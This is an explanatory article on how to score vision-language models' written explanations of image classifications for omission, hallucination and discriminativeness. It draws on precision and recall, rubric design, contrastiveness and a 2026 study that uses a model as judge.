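# Scoring natural-language explanations of image classifications for groundedness, hallucination and omission

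## What is scored when an image classifier explains itself in words

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph and a short list of candidate labels, it can act as an image classifier by picking a label, and it can also write a sentence or two explaining why that label fits. The label is easy to score by checking whether it matches the true class, but the explanation is harder to score because many different sentences could justify the same label, and a sentence can be partly right.

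An image classifier might be shown a photograph of a flower with six white, pointed petals around an orange centre and asked to choose between two species. It chooses correctly and adds, "The flower has five white petals with pointed tips." This explanation gets the colour and shape right but the number of petals wrong, and it omits the orange centre. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from preliminary experiments, in which a model identified a flower's species correctly but got its petal count wrong.

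This model's label is correct, so it gets a perfect accuracy score, but anyone who reads the explanation to check the label or to learn to tell the two species apart is left with a false belief about the flower. If the other species has five petals, the explanation even supports the label the model rejected.

A mismatch can also occur when a model describes a flower well but gives it the wrong name. The people who rated explanations for *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of visual question answering (answering written questions about an image), were warned about both cases in their instructions. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues therefore record label accuracy and explanation quality separately, and under their rating instructions the label must not raise or lower an explanation's score.

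*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), a benchmark for explanations in visual question answering and similar tasks, combines task performance and explanation quality into one overall score, S_O = S_T × S_E. S_T is the task score, and S_E is the average explanation score over only the examples the model answered correctly. The best model scored 80.5 on the task and 71.5 on explanations on one dataset, for an overall score of 57.6. In effect, every explanation of a wrong answer gets zero, which Kayser and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The overall score makes sense for ranking whole systems, because a model can't score highly by explaining only a few easy answers well, but it doesn't show whether a mislabelled flower was described accurately.

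### Two directions of comparison

With the label set aside, what remains is a comparison between an image and a text, and one can start it from either end.

The rater goes through the salient concepts in the image, which are the things the explanation should mention, and looks for each one in the text. A concept may be an object (a petal), an attribute (white) or a relation (petals around a centre). A salient concept missing from the text is an omission. The rater also checks each of the explanation's claims, meaning its statements about the image, against the image itself. A claim that the image does not support is a hallucination.

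Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues rate each direction from 1 to 5. They call freedom from omissions "textual groundedness", though other researchers often use "grounded" for the opposite direction, to mean that what the text mentions is in the image.

The two directions correspond to recall and precision, a standard pair of measures. Let S be the set of salient concepts in the image and M the subset that the explanation mentions correctly. Let C be the set of claims in the explanation and T the subset that is true of the image. Then

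$$\text{recall} = \frac{|M|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|T|}{|C|}$$

Omissions lower recall and hallucinations lower precision. Neither number is much use alone, because a single safe claim ("the flower is white") gives a precision of 1, and a text that lists everything anyone could see in the picture gives a recall of 1.

Researchers who evaluate image captions have used this pair for years. THUMB, a rubric for human raters on which *VCRScore* (2025) is modeled, uses precision for the accuracy of the information in a caption and recall for how much of the image's salient information the caption covers. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) defines CHAIR, a common measure of hallucination in captions, as the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of all objects mentioned. This is one minus precision, with the claims restricted to objects.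 CHAIR would therefore detect no error in the flower explanation, because the image does contain the petals that the explanation mentions.

Suppose the flower's salient concepts are its six petals, white colour, pointed tips and orange centre, and the explanation's claims are five petals, white, and pointed. Two of the three claims are true, so precision is 2/3. The explanation describes two of the four concepts correctly, so recall is 2/4. If it had also included a nonexistent hairy stem, precision would fall to 2/4 and recall would not change. If it had included the orange centre instead of the stem, both would be 3/4.

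Unlike the other errors, the wrong petal count is wrong in two ways. "Five petals" is a false claim, and the true concept, six petals, is missing from the text. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) makes this explicit for a different task, checking a text against structured data. It labels each unit of information as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra. An omitted unit lowers only recall and an extra unit lowers only precision, while an incorrect unit is included in the denominator of both.

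A wrong count can be scored in more than one way. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016), a measure for captions, stores a number as an attribute of an object, like its colour, so a wrong number is a single error. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues give numbers a separate criterion, concept counting, which is the share of countable features that the explanation counts correctly. For the flower, that share is zero out of one. With a separate criterion, a miscount that might decide between two species is no longer hidden among the correct colours and shapes. But "five petals" is also a hallucination under the definition above, so a rater using both criteria has to decide whether to penalise it twice.

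All of these fractions depend on someone's decisions about which concepts are salient and where one claim ends and the next begins. Dropping the orange centre from the list of salient concepts raises recall from 2/4 to 2/3, with no change in the text. Anderson and colleagues count every object as a separate unit, so in their scheme "there are petals" would be a fourth claim, a true one, and precision would be 3/4.

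Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, show how much can hang on such choices. They split a caption into the smallest units of information that make sense by themselves, have a model check each unit against the image, and compare the units with a reference description that human experts have broken up in the same way. If a unit is true but absent from the reference, they add it to both the top and the bottom of the recall fraction:

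$$\text{recall} = \frac{|Q| + |X|}{|O| + |X|}$$

Here O is the set of reference units, Q is the set of units that the caption and the reference share, and X is the set of true units that only the caption has. The correction is fair to a caption that is richer than its reference, but it can raise recall without reducing omissions. For example, if a caption covers two of four reference units and adds two true extras, its recall rises from 2/4 to 4/6 even though it still omits two reference units.

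Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues compute neither precision nor recall. Their raters score omission and hallucination by roughly how many errors they notice, without a list of concepts or claims drawn up beforehand. Precision and recall are still the clearest way to understand what the ratings are meant to measure.

### From matching words to checking the image

The first researchers to generate explanations of this kind scored them much more crudely. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built what was by their account the first deep-learning system to justify its image classifications in natural language. They trained it on photographs of 200 North American bird species. An explanation had to be true of the particular image and mention what sets the class apart. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" accurately describes a western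 grebe, but it could equally describe a Laysan albatross. The grebe's red eye distinguishes the two. The second requirement is called discriminativeness, and precision and recall do not capture it, since a text can be both true and thorough without favouring one label over another.

Hendricks and colleagues also distinguished justification, which shows how the visible evidence fits the label, from introspection, which reports how the model arrived at the label. They aimed only at justification. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what determined the prediction, and this cannot be settled by comparing the text with the image.

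"Generating Visual Explanations" measured whether a sentence was true of its image by comparing it with sentences that people had written about the same photograph. It used METEOR, which matches words and their synonyms, and CIDEr, which counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones. One comparison system received only the species name, so it produced the same sentence for every bird of a species. Another received only the photograph. The system without the photograph scored higher on "image relevance", 27.9 against 27.7 on METEOR and 43.8 against 42.0 on CIDEr. The margins are small, but a measure of whether a text fits an image should not rank a system that never received the image above one that did. The measure seems to reward vocabulary typical of the species. For downy woodpeckers, the system without the photograph always mentioned a red spot on the head, which was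 true of one photograph in the paper and false of the next.

Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) address this failure in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, noting that a model can learn to name attributes that are common in a class even when the image shows no evidence of them. They had crowdworkers check explanations for 2,000 bird photographs, phrase by phrase. For the 2016 model, about 77% of the phrases were correct, but only about 52% of the sentences were correct throughout. How good the explanations look therefore depends on whether one scores phrases or whole sentences. The team then added a second model that picked the candidate sentence with the best visual support. This raised the share of fully correct sentences to around 60% but barely changed the share of correct phrases.

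Kayser and colleagues made the general case against scoring explanations by word overlap. Suppose the question is whether the girl in a picture is happy and the answer is yes. One good explanation is that she has a big smile, and another is that her team has just scored a goal. These state different facts and have almost no words in common, so a measure that compares an explanation with one reference sentence will mark down whichever one the reference writer didn't think of. Anderson and colleagues had already shown that word overlap can mislead for captions, since two captions can share the phrase "standing on top of a" when one is about a girl on a tennis court and the other about a giraffe in a field. The problem is worse for explanations, because two accurate captions of one picture at least report the same scene, while two accurate explanations may give different reasons.

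Kayser and colleagues tested this on 3,566 explanations that people had also rated, using Spearman's rank correlation (ρ). It measures how similarly two raters order the explanations from worst to best. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and -1 means the reverse order. Only the order matters, so if one rater gives four explanations 5, 4, 3 and 2 and another gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, ρ is 1 even though the two never agree on a score.

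The best of the ten automatic measures had a correlation (ρ) of 0.293 with the human ratings. On a dataset of film scenes that require common sense, where the explanations are more speculative and so have more acceptable forms, several of the usual word-overlap measures showed no significant correlation. The measures did better on a dataset of simpler questions, up to 0.438, so they have some value but are weakest where explanations vary most.

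This left human raters as the standard. Kayser and colleagues mainly asked them whether the explanation justified the answer, and also asked what was wrong with it. Depending on the model, 16% to 25% of explanations were untrue to the image, and 23% to 26% did not sufficiently justify the answer. The second group can include true statements. For example, "Because it's cloudy" may be accurate and still fail to show that the sea is not calm. One overall question mixes these failures, which is a reason to rate them separately.

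Two later developments led to current practice. First, a single model began to write both the answer and the explanation. In most early systems, one model answered and a separate language model then wrote the explanation. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, had one model write both as a single piece of text, as vision-language models now do when a user asks them to explain a label. Sammani and colleagues agreed that human evaluation was the best check on whether explanations are true, but complained that it was expensive and tedious. Second, models became good enough at reading images to take over some of the checking. Ye and colleagues compared caption measures with human ratings of 500 captions and found a linear correlation of 0.05 for CIDEr, against 0.66 for their own method, which checks each unit of information against the picture.

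### The design of the 2026 study

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues apply these ideas to image classification, using four vision-language models as classifiers (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout). Three of the four date from 2025, so their scores are little evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do, but the scoring method does not depend on the models tested.

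The models receive no extra training for the task. Each prompt contains support images, which are labelled examples of the candidate classes, followed by a query image for the model to classify and explain. Each prompt has two, three or four candidate classes, with one or five support images per class. The images come from four public datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures of everyday things such as vehicles and animals) and collections covering 47 kinds of texture, 102 flower species, and 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The prompt instructs the model to rely on visible evidence and not use outside knowledge. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether the model follows this instruction, because the datasets are well known and the classes may have appeared in its training data.

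Every query image goes through five conditions. One is a baseline in which the model gives only the label. The other four demand an explanation in an increasingly formal format. For the flower above, with the petals counted correctly this time, the outputs might look roughly like this:

| Condition | What the model has to write | Possible output for the flower |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The class label | Species A |
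| Prose | A brief explanation from visible evidence | The flower has six white petals with pointed tips. |
| Feature list | The smallest sufficient set of visible features, as short noun phrases | six petals; white colour; pointed tips |
| Feature-value rules | Features with their values, a rule for each class, and the rule that applies | Petal number: 6. IF petal number = 6 THEN species A. IF petal number = 5 THEN species B. The first rule applies. |
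| Logic axioms | Formal class definitions, the features found in the query image, and the definition that applies | SpeciesA ≡ hasVisualFeature(SixPetals) ⊓ hasVisualFeature(White) |

The last format uses Description Logic, a formal language for defining classes. In the example, ≡ means "is defined as" and ⊓ means "and". Such output is useful because software can check its logic, though not whether the petals are in the image.

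The numbers of classes and support images combine into six settings, and each setting supplies twelve classifications for every combination of model, dataset and condition. With four models, four datasets and four explanation formats, that makes 4,608 explanations. (The paper also gives a figure of 2,080 runs. This is a different unit, and it includes the label-only baseline.)

Each explanation receives nine ratings from 1 to 5. Textual groundedness, freedom from hallucination and concept counting compare the explanation with the image. Local discriminativeness rates how well the named features separate the predicted class from the other candidates in that trial. The other five are comprehensibility, conciseness, specificity, instruction following and logical coherence, and a rater could score most of them with little more than a glance at the image.

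A separate model, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, acts as the judge and scores the explanations against a written rubric. For each explanation, it receives the query image, the candidate labels, the classifier's whole output, a description of the required format, and the rubric. Three researchers rated only a sample of 192 explanations, as a check.

The judge knows which label the classifier chose, which affects how to read the results. It is instructed to ignore whether that label is right, but it can also see the image and may well recognise the flower, so scoring the explanation separately from the label depends on the judge following its instructions.

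The judge also receives no support images, to save computing costs. This often makes no difference for a prose explanation, but a rule such as "IF petal number = 5 THEN species B" is a generalisation from photographs of species B. Without those photographs, the judge can only rely on its prior knowledge of the species.

Last, the judge returns only nine whole numbers. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues can point to the unit of information that their method marked as omitted or incorrect. A textual groundedness score of 3 from this judge comes with no list of the concepts it looked for, so readers cannot tell whether the orange centre was among them.

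## Omission and the question of which concepts are salient

A rater who marks an omission must have some list of concepts in mind, even if nobody has written it down. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues use three different words for what belongs on that list. In their rubric, a well-grounded explanation mentions every "relevant" concept in the image and captures all "salient" objects, attributes and spatial relationships. The rater then scores it by its omissions of "key" concepts:

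| Score | Level | Omissions of key concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not grounded | Severe |
| 2 | Weakly grounded | Major |
| 3 | Moderately grounded | Few |
| 4 | Strongly grounded | One |
| 5 | Perfectly grounded | None |

The scale's bottom two levels grade omissions by seriousness and its top three by number, so it has problems even when raters agree on the list.

Under the rubric, the text should also give "an exhaustive account of the visual scene", which is much more than mentioning what is relevant. An exhaustive account of a photograph of a flower includes the lawn behind it, which an account of what identifies the species would leave out. The rubric has no rule for choosing between these two kinds of account, and a textual groundedness score can depend heavily on the choice.

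### Three uses of "grounded"

The criterion's name adds to the confusion, because *Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, uses "grounded" in the opposite sense. In PROVE, the paper's benchmark of written questions about images, a question and its answer are grounded if a program can confirm them against a detailed description of the picture. "There are four puppies" is grounded if there are four puppies, no matter how much else the sentence leaves out.

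The rubric cites *Improving Visual Grounding with Visual-Linguistic Verification and Iterative Reasoning* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which uses "grounding" in yet another sense. Visual grounding is the task of finding the object that a phrase refers to. Given a photograph and a phrase such as "the dog on the left", the model returns a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the dog. The model learns in training to bring this box closer to the correct one. The task doesn't measure what a phrase leaves out, and a good phrase leaves out nearly everything, since its purpose is to single out one object. The paper therefore doesn't support the idea that an explanation should cover the whole scene.

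Locating a phrase in an image and checking a statement against the image are at least closely related tasks. Prabhu and colleagues use a phrase-locating model to help decide whether an image supports a statement, since finding a brown dog in the image is some evidence that there is one. Both tasks start from the text, whereas textual groundedness starts from the image.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues use "grounded" in both senses. Their prompt for prose explanations tells the classifier to write something "grounded only in observable visual evidence", meaning that it should not invent anything. The judge model receives the same phrase in its description of the prose format, but has to score textual groundedness in the sense of coverage. If the judge confused the two senses, it would penalise an invented feature twice, once under groundedness and once under hallucination, and readers could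 not tell this from the nine bare numbers it returns. "Omission" is a safer word for what the criterion is supposed to measure.

### Three readings of "salient"

Suppose the flower from the earlier examples also has a green stem and narrow leaves. A bee is on one petal, and a second bud, a clay pot and a lawn are in view. The classifier has to choose between species A and species B, which looks the same except that it has five petals and a yellow centre. The classifier picks species A and generates the explanation, "The flower has six white petals with pointed tips around an orange centre."

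That sentence mentions four things: the number of petals, their colour, their shape, and the centre. Whether it omits anything depends on the list:

| What counts as salient | Concepts on the list | Mentioned | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible in the photograph | The flower's six features, plus the bee, bud, pot and lawn | 4 of 10 | 1 or 2 |
| Everything visible on the flower | Petal number, petal colour, petal shape, centre, stem, leaves | 4 of 6 | 3 |
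| Every feature that separates species A from species B | Petal number, centre colour | 2 of 2 | 5 |
| A smallest set of features sufficient for the label | Petal number | 1 of 1 | 5 |

The same true sentence can score anywhere from the bottom of the scale to the top, depending on which concepts count as salient. Even raters who agree that "salient" means "visible" can disagree about where the subject of the photograph ends, and that alone changes the sentence's score from 4 of 6 concepts to 4 of 10.

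A single list of everything visible in an image would serve for every explanation of that image, because the list doesn't depend on the label or on the rival classes. But such a list has no natural end. Prabhu and colleagues started from human-written captions that average 136 words and extracted about 41 separate facts per image, but they concede that no caption can capture every aspect of an image. An explanation that recited 41 facts would also be a poor one, since the reader would have to work out which of them mattered.

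A minimal sufficient set of concepts avoids this. The term is defined precisely in work on concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's behaviour through concepts like "harbour" or "forest" and need not involve written text. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase some of a list of concepts from a classifier's internal representation of an image. A set of concepts is sufficient if the classifier still gives the same label when only that set remains, and minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient.

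The definition is clear, but it rarely picks out a single set. For photographs that one classifier correctly recognised as cars, one of the team's search methods found an average of about 548 minimal sufficient sets per image, from a vocabulary of 300 concepts. The flower example has the same problem on a small scale. Either the petal number or the orange centre is enough to identify species A. A rater expecting petal number would mark an omission in "The flower has an orange centre", although that explanation is also sufficient.

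The set of concepts that is sufficient for a classifier can differ from the set that is sufficient for a reader. In the experiments of Canizales and colleagues, the concept "forest" was enough for a classifier to label some images as deer, but a person checking the label would hardly accept "there is a forest" as a reason. A text that gives the set sufficient for a reader may leave out what determined the prediction, which would be a failure of faithfulness.

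Under the remaining reading, an explanation should mention whatever separates the predicted class from the alternatives. This is close to discriminativeness, as in the example of the grebe's red eye. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues define a local version, which considers only the candidate classes in the current prompt, and a global version, which considers every class in the dataset. They scored only the local version because the global one needs knowledge from outside a single trial.

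Both versions depend on the share of an explanation's features that are "pathognomonic", a medical term for a sign that identifies a disease by itself. An explanation scores 1 if none of its features are pathognomonic and 5 if all of them are, and the three levels between cover roughly a third of the range each. In the example sentence, two of the four features separate the species, so the share is 50% and the score is 3. If the sentence mentioned all ten visible concepts, the share would drop to 20% and the score to 2, while textual groundedness on the ten-concept list would rise to 5. Because the two scores can conflict, a model needs to be told which one matters more to the rater.

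Local discriminativeness also doesn't measure omission. "The flower has an orange centre" would score 5 because the one feature it mentions is a separating one, even though it leaves out the petal number. A rater would need a list of the separating features to count how many an explanation omits, and none of the nine criteria calls for one. Textual groundedness could measure this kind of omission if the rubric defined "salient" as "separating".

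The absence of a feature can help to identify what an image shows, but a list of visible concepts leaves it out. If species B had spotted petals, for example, the absence of spots would help to identify species A. Canizales and colleagues can represent such absences because they record whether each concept is positively or negatively present. In one of their examples, the label "ship" changes if they erase a positive value for "bay" together with a negative value for "countryside".

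Other features are comparative. An explanation might say that a flower has broader petals than the other examples, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues point out that a judge shown only the query image can't check this. They expect a similar problem with pet breeds, where a coat marking may identify a breed only in comparison with the other breeds in the prompt. The judge also can't tell whether an explanation has left out such a comparison.

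Raters also need a rule for vague mentions. "A brightly coloured centre" is true of the flower, but also of species B, whose centre is yellow. A rater who lists "centre" would count the concept as mentioned, and one who lists "orange centre" probably would not. The more specific the listed concepts are, the more omissions a rater will find in the same text.

### The rubric against its own prompts

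The instructions to the classifier in the 2026 study all favour short answers: brief prose, the smallest sufficient set of features, a small set of rules (if possible one per class), and "minimal and concise" axioms.

A model that follows these instructions will leave out the bee, the pot and probably the stem. It will then lose points for textual groundedness if the judge interprets "exhaustive" literally. A separate conciseness criterion gives full marks only if nothing could be removed without losing meaning. The judge also reads, in the description of the feature-list format, that the model had to produce "a minimal list". A judge could reasonably forgive omissions because of this, or could apply the rubric literally, and the prompt doesn't specify which to do.

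The average scores fit this conflict. Conciseness is close to the maximum in all four formats, from 4.81 for prose to 4.97 for feature lists, while textual groundedness is well below it:

| Model | Prose | Feature list | Rules | Logic axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.76 | 3.94 | 4.24 | 3.16 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.48 | 3.71 | 3.92 | 2.96 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.66 | 1.06 |
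| LLaMA 4 Scout | 3.48 | 3.30 | 2.97 | 2.05 |
| All four | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.31 |

These models may have seen the stem and left it out because the prompt told them to be brief, so the 3.62 for prose does not establish that they overlook things in the image. None of the four formats requires a thorough description, so there is no baseline for how high the same models would score if they tried to be complete.

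The averages hint at how the judge interprets "salient". If the judge counted everything visible as salient, it would be unlikely to give short lists of noun phrases an average of 3.62, which is between "few" omissions and "one". If it counted every feature that separates the class from competing classes, adding classes should have increased omissions, because each new class can introduce another feature that the explanation ought to mention. Yet Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues found no significant change in textual groundedness as the number of classes rose from two to four, although local discriminativeness fell from 3.86 to 3.40. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that the judge treats a moderate number of concepts as salient and that these depend mainly on the query image.

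The explanation format affects the scores. The rules format makes a model write more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 26B both got their highest scores with it. LLaMA 4 Scout scored lower on rules than on prose, so the overall average of 3.70 combines changes in opposite directions.

The low average for axioms is due in large part to one model. Qwen3 VL 8B scored 1.06, so nearly all of its explanations got the lowest possible mark. Without it, the average for axioms would be about 2.72. The same model tied for the highest score on prose, so it can evidently name visible features. Its axioms scored 1.09 for specificity but 5.00 for conciseness and 4.16 for freedom from hallucination. Outputs with the right symbols and almost no visual content would produce this combination, because a text that names no features is short and contains little that could be false. One possible cause is the prompt,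 which illustrates the format with placeholders such as "F1" and "F2" where the features should go. A model that copied the placeholders would get similar scores. Whatever the cause, the 1.06 probably reflects trouble with the format more than a failure to notice visible features.

### Measuring omission with an inventory

The obvious remedy is to write down the list of salient concepts before anyone scores the text. Prabhu and colleagues do this for visual question answering with a scene graph, a structured description of an image made up of short entries for objects ("puppy"), their attributes ("puppy, four") and the relations between them. They took the entries from detailed human-written captions of about 5,000 images and had a language model use them to write question-answer pairs, of which 10,600 remained after filtering.

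To score a model's response, they turn both the response and the reference answer into entries of the same kind. They then remove from the reference any entry that the question already contains, since repeating the question deserves no credit. If R is the set of remaining reference entries and G the set of entries in the response, their helpfulness score is a form of recall:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \frac{\text{number of entries in } R \text{ with a close match in } G}{|R|}$$

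A match is close if its similarity in meaning, measured numerically, passes a threshold of 0.75. In a test on the responses of four models, this score had a linear correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of helpfulness, compared with 0.58 for the best of three judge models. This is good evidence that a written list helps, although people rated whether a response was helpful, not whether it covered the picture.

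The denominator is based on the reference answer, not the whole scene graph. If the question is what colour the planes are, a response isn't penalised for leaving out the cargo carts. Letting the question determine which concepts are salient is a sensible way to avoid endless lists. For image classification, the question would be why this flower is species A and not species B, and someone would have to write a reference explanation for each image and each set of rival species. Kayser and colleagues' objection to scoring against a single reference would then apply.

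Matching by similarity can treat a fact as mostly covered even when the response gives a wrong value, if the wording is close enough to the reference. In one published example, the bricks at the bottom of a wall are grey in the reference and white in the model's response, but the response still scores 78.1 out of 100 for helpfulness. In another, the response gives the time on a pocket watch as 10:10 instead of 8:30 and scores 73.7. The matching would have to be stricter for flowers, where the difference between five and six petals may determine the classification.

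An inventory takes less work to build if it starts from the class instead of the image. Canizales and colleagues had a judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, sort a vocabulary of concepts into those relevant and irrelevant to a given behaviour, such as correctly recognising ships. They used the result to check whether a classifier relied on sensible concepts. It often did, but many of its minimal sets mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. For example, one set for ships contained "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea".

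The relevant half of such a vocabulary could also serve as a checklist for omissions in a written explanation, though Canizales and colleagues did not use it that way. Its main advantage is that anyone can read the list and dispute it. For instance, Canizales and colleagues regard the water around a ship as a feature that accompanies the label without causing it. A rater using a checklist built on that view would not penalise an explanation for leaving out the water, but a rater who wanted an exhaustive account would.

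The checklist would need a second step that checks each image, because a feature relevant to a class may not be visible in every photograph. An orange centre, for example, may be relevant to species A but hidden in a photograph taken from behind. Without this step, the method would record omissions of features that couldn't be seen in the image.

### Measuring omission without one

*Believing without Seeing* starts from a problem with all such lists. If a model is asked what time of day a photograph shows and its explanation doesn't mention the clock on the wall, a reader of the explanation cannot know that it should have. The paper instead uses contrastiveness, the degree to which an explanation supports the chosen answer more than the other possible answers. The idea is that an explanation with all the relevant details would rule out the other answers, so if one remains plausible, something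 is probably missing.

The calculation has three steps. A language model first masks every mention of the possible answers in the explanation, because otherwise a text could score well just by repeating its answer. It then turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon." Finally, an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, gives the probability that the masked explanation entails each statement. If E is the masked explanation, h₀ the statement for the chosen answer and hⱼ the statement for each possible answer, including the chosen one, then

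$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{P(E \text{ entails } h_0)}{\sum_j P(E \text{ entails } h_j)}$$

In the paper's own example, a model answers "noon" when the right answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions the presence of a clock, but not the time on it, and adds that the light and shadows suggest a high sun. The entailment probabilities are 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, so the score is

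$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01} \approx 0.57$$

The explanation strongly supports noon but supports afternoon nearly as well. Reading the clock would have distinguished the two, and the low score reflects this omission even though no list of salient concepts included a clock.

Contrastiveness and local discriminativeness can give different results, because contrastiveness depends on the whole text and local discriminativeness on individual features. Suppose species A has six white petals, species B has five white petals and species C has six yellow petals. Neither "six petals" nor "white" identifies species A alone, so a strict rater would find no pathognomonic features in "six white petals" and give it a 1. Together, though, the two features rule out both B and C. If the entailment probabilities were 0.9 for A and 0.1 for each of the others, contrastiveness would be 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.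 The contrastiveness score is more reasonable, since people often identify things by a combination of ordinary features.

The score depends on which alternatives are compared. If "afternoon" were not among the options, the same explanation of the same photograph would score 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. For questions without fixed options, the researchers had a language model generate plausible wrong answers, and they acknowledge that the quality of those answers limits the quality of the score. Wrong answers that are too easy to rule out inflate the score, while those that are nearly right lower it even when the reasoning is sound. Image classification with two to four listed classes avoids this problem because the prompt already contains the alternatives.

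Specialist classes are a problem for an entailment model because it can infer "this is species A" from "six white petals" only if it has information about the species. This is less of an obstacle for commonsense questions, which were among the tasks in *Believing without Seeing*. For flowers, the model would probably need descriptions of the candidate species, which someone would have to write or check.

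Because the score is a ratio, it can also be high when the support is weak. An explanation that entails the chosen answer with a probability of 0.02, and each of two rivals with a probability of 0.001, would score about 0.91. The numerator is therefore worth reporting alongside the score. The calculation also never uses the image, so a fabricated detail can raise the score as easily as a real one. For this reason, the researchers pair contrastiveness with a check of the explanation's claims against the picture.

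Contrastiveness therefore measures only one kind of omission. It can show that an explanation fails to rule out a rival label, but not which missing feature would have ruled it out, and it does not detect that the bee and the pot were left out. Failing to rule out a rival is probably the omission that matters most to someone deciding whether to believe a label, but the measure is of little use to someone who wants to know what was in the photograph.

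### Objects that models represent but do not mention

Recent work on captions suggests that when a model's description gets a low coverage score, the model has often seen what it left out. In *PatchGate*, Ko, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for objects that a vision-language model represents internally but doesn't mention in its description. They gave LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an older open model, an image with no question or instruction. The model divides the image into 576 patches, and the researchers converted its internal state for each patch into probabilities over words. They treated a high probability for "flag" at any patch as evidence that the model had registered a flag.

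About 23% of the objects that the model's ordinary captions had not mentioned were actually in the picture. The internal evidence separated these well from the absent objects. In a pair with one of each, the visible object had the stronger evidence about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also tested whether the model could use this evidence. As the model wrote each caption, they raised the probability of words for objects with strong evidence and lowered the probability of words for objects with weak evidence. The share of visible objects that the captions mentioned rose from 49.4% to 56.0%. With a list of objects from a separate detection model, the same procedure reached at most 51.3%. So the captioning model contained the information in a form that could change what it wrote.

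That doesn't account for most omissions, since 44% of the visible objects were still missing afterwards. The effect was also much smaller on the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where coverage rose from 58.8% to 60.2%. Newer models may already use more of their evidence, or the method may suit LLaVA better.

Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two Causes, Not One* that the information gets lost because a model often picks up an object's visual features but has too little confidence when it turns them into words. In their main example, a photograph shows a person holding a spoon, but the model answers "no" when asked whether there is a spoon. Yet maps of the model's attention, which show the parts of the image it gives most weight to, highlight the right place.

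This is weaker evidence than Ko and colleagues', because it is a single case and the question contained the word "spoon", which may have directed the model's attention to anything spoon-shaped. Si and colleagues also found that strengthening the model's attention to the regions it already favoured made it answer "yes" more often, whether or not the object was there. Attention to the right region therefore doesn't establish that the model recognised the object.

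The same result helps to explain why attempts to reduce omissions can backfire. Si and colleagues found that visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's output for the original image with its output for a distorted one, reduced omissions but increased hallucinations. Ko and colleagues saw the same pattern in captions, where the method raised coverage from 49.4% to 51.7% but also raised the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated from 7.5% to 8.9%. Their own method improved both figures, so the trade-off is not inevitable, but a single combined score could easily hide it when it occurs.

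All of these experiments concern captions or yes/no questions, where leaving out a visible object is an error. A classifier that leaves the clay pot out of its explanation, however, may have represented the pot and correctly ignored it. Reading the model's internal evidence could help separate such cases from failures to represent the object, but so far only for whole objects. Ko and colleagues note that their method does not directly address attributes, relations or counts, and those properties distinguish one flower species from another.

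## Hallucination and what counts as a claim

An explanation can mention every salient concept and still get some of them wrong, or add features that the image doesn't contain. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues score this with a criterion they call "hallucination-free", which has five levels:

| Score | Hallucinations in the explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Severe |
| 2 | Major |
| 3 | Few |
| 4 | One |
| 5 | None |

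The rubric describes what to check in two ways. In one, every relevant "concept" in the explanation has to be visible in the image. In the other, any "claims" in the explanation have to be verifiable there. The two checks give the same result for "the flower has white petals" but different results for "the stem has no thorns". A rater who checks concepts would mark a hallucination in the second example because no thorns are visible, while a rater who checks claims would not, because anyone looking at the photograph can confirm that the stem has none.

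The judge model gave high average scores in all four formats:

| Model | Prose | Feature list | Rules | Logic axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.49 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.61 | 4.91 | 4.88 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 4.35 | 4.83 | 4.81 | 4.16 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 4.40 | 4.72 | 4.57 | 4.40 |
| All four | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.40 |

Every model did better with feature lists than with prose. The prompts seem a more likely cause than lists covering less, since both formats averaged 3.62 for textual groundedness. The feature-list prompt rules out interpretations, causal explanations and full sentences. The prose prompt calls for an explanation of why the evidence supports the label, and such explanations tend to include comparisons and inferences, which are easier to get wrong and harder to check. The averages alone can't confirm that the prompts caused the difference.

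### Why saying little is safe

The top levels of the scale are based on the number of errors, so an extra claim can lower the score but never raise it. An explanation that makes a single safe claim, such as "the flower is white", gets a 5 however much it omits. Vagueness also reduces the risk of error. "The flower has several pale petals around a brighter centre" makes a handful of claims, but they would be true of almost any flower in the dataset with light petals.

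Missing content has little effect on the score for freedom from hallucination, as LLaMA 4 Scout's scores show. Its textual groundedness fell from 3.48 for prose to 2.05 for axioms, while its average for freedom from hallucination was 4.40 for both.

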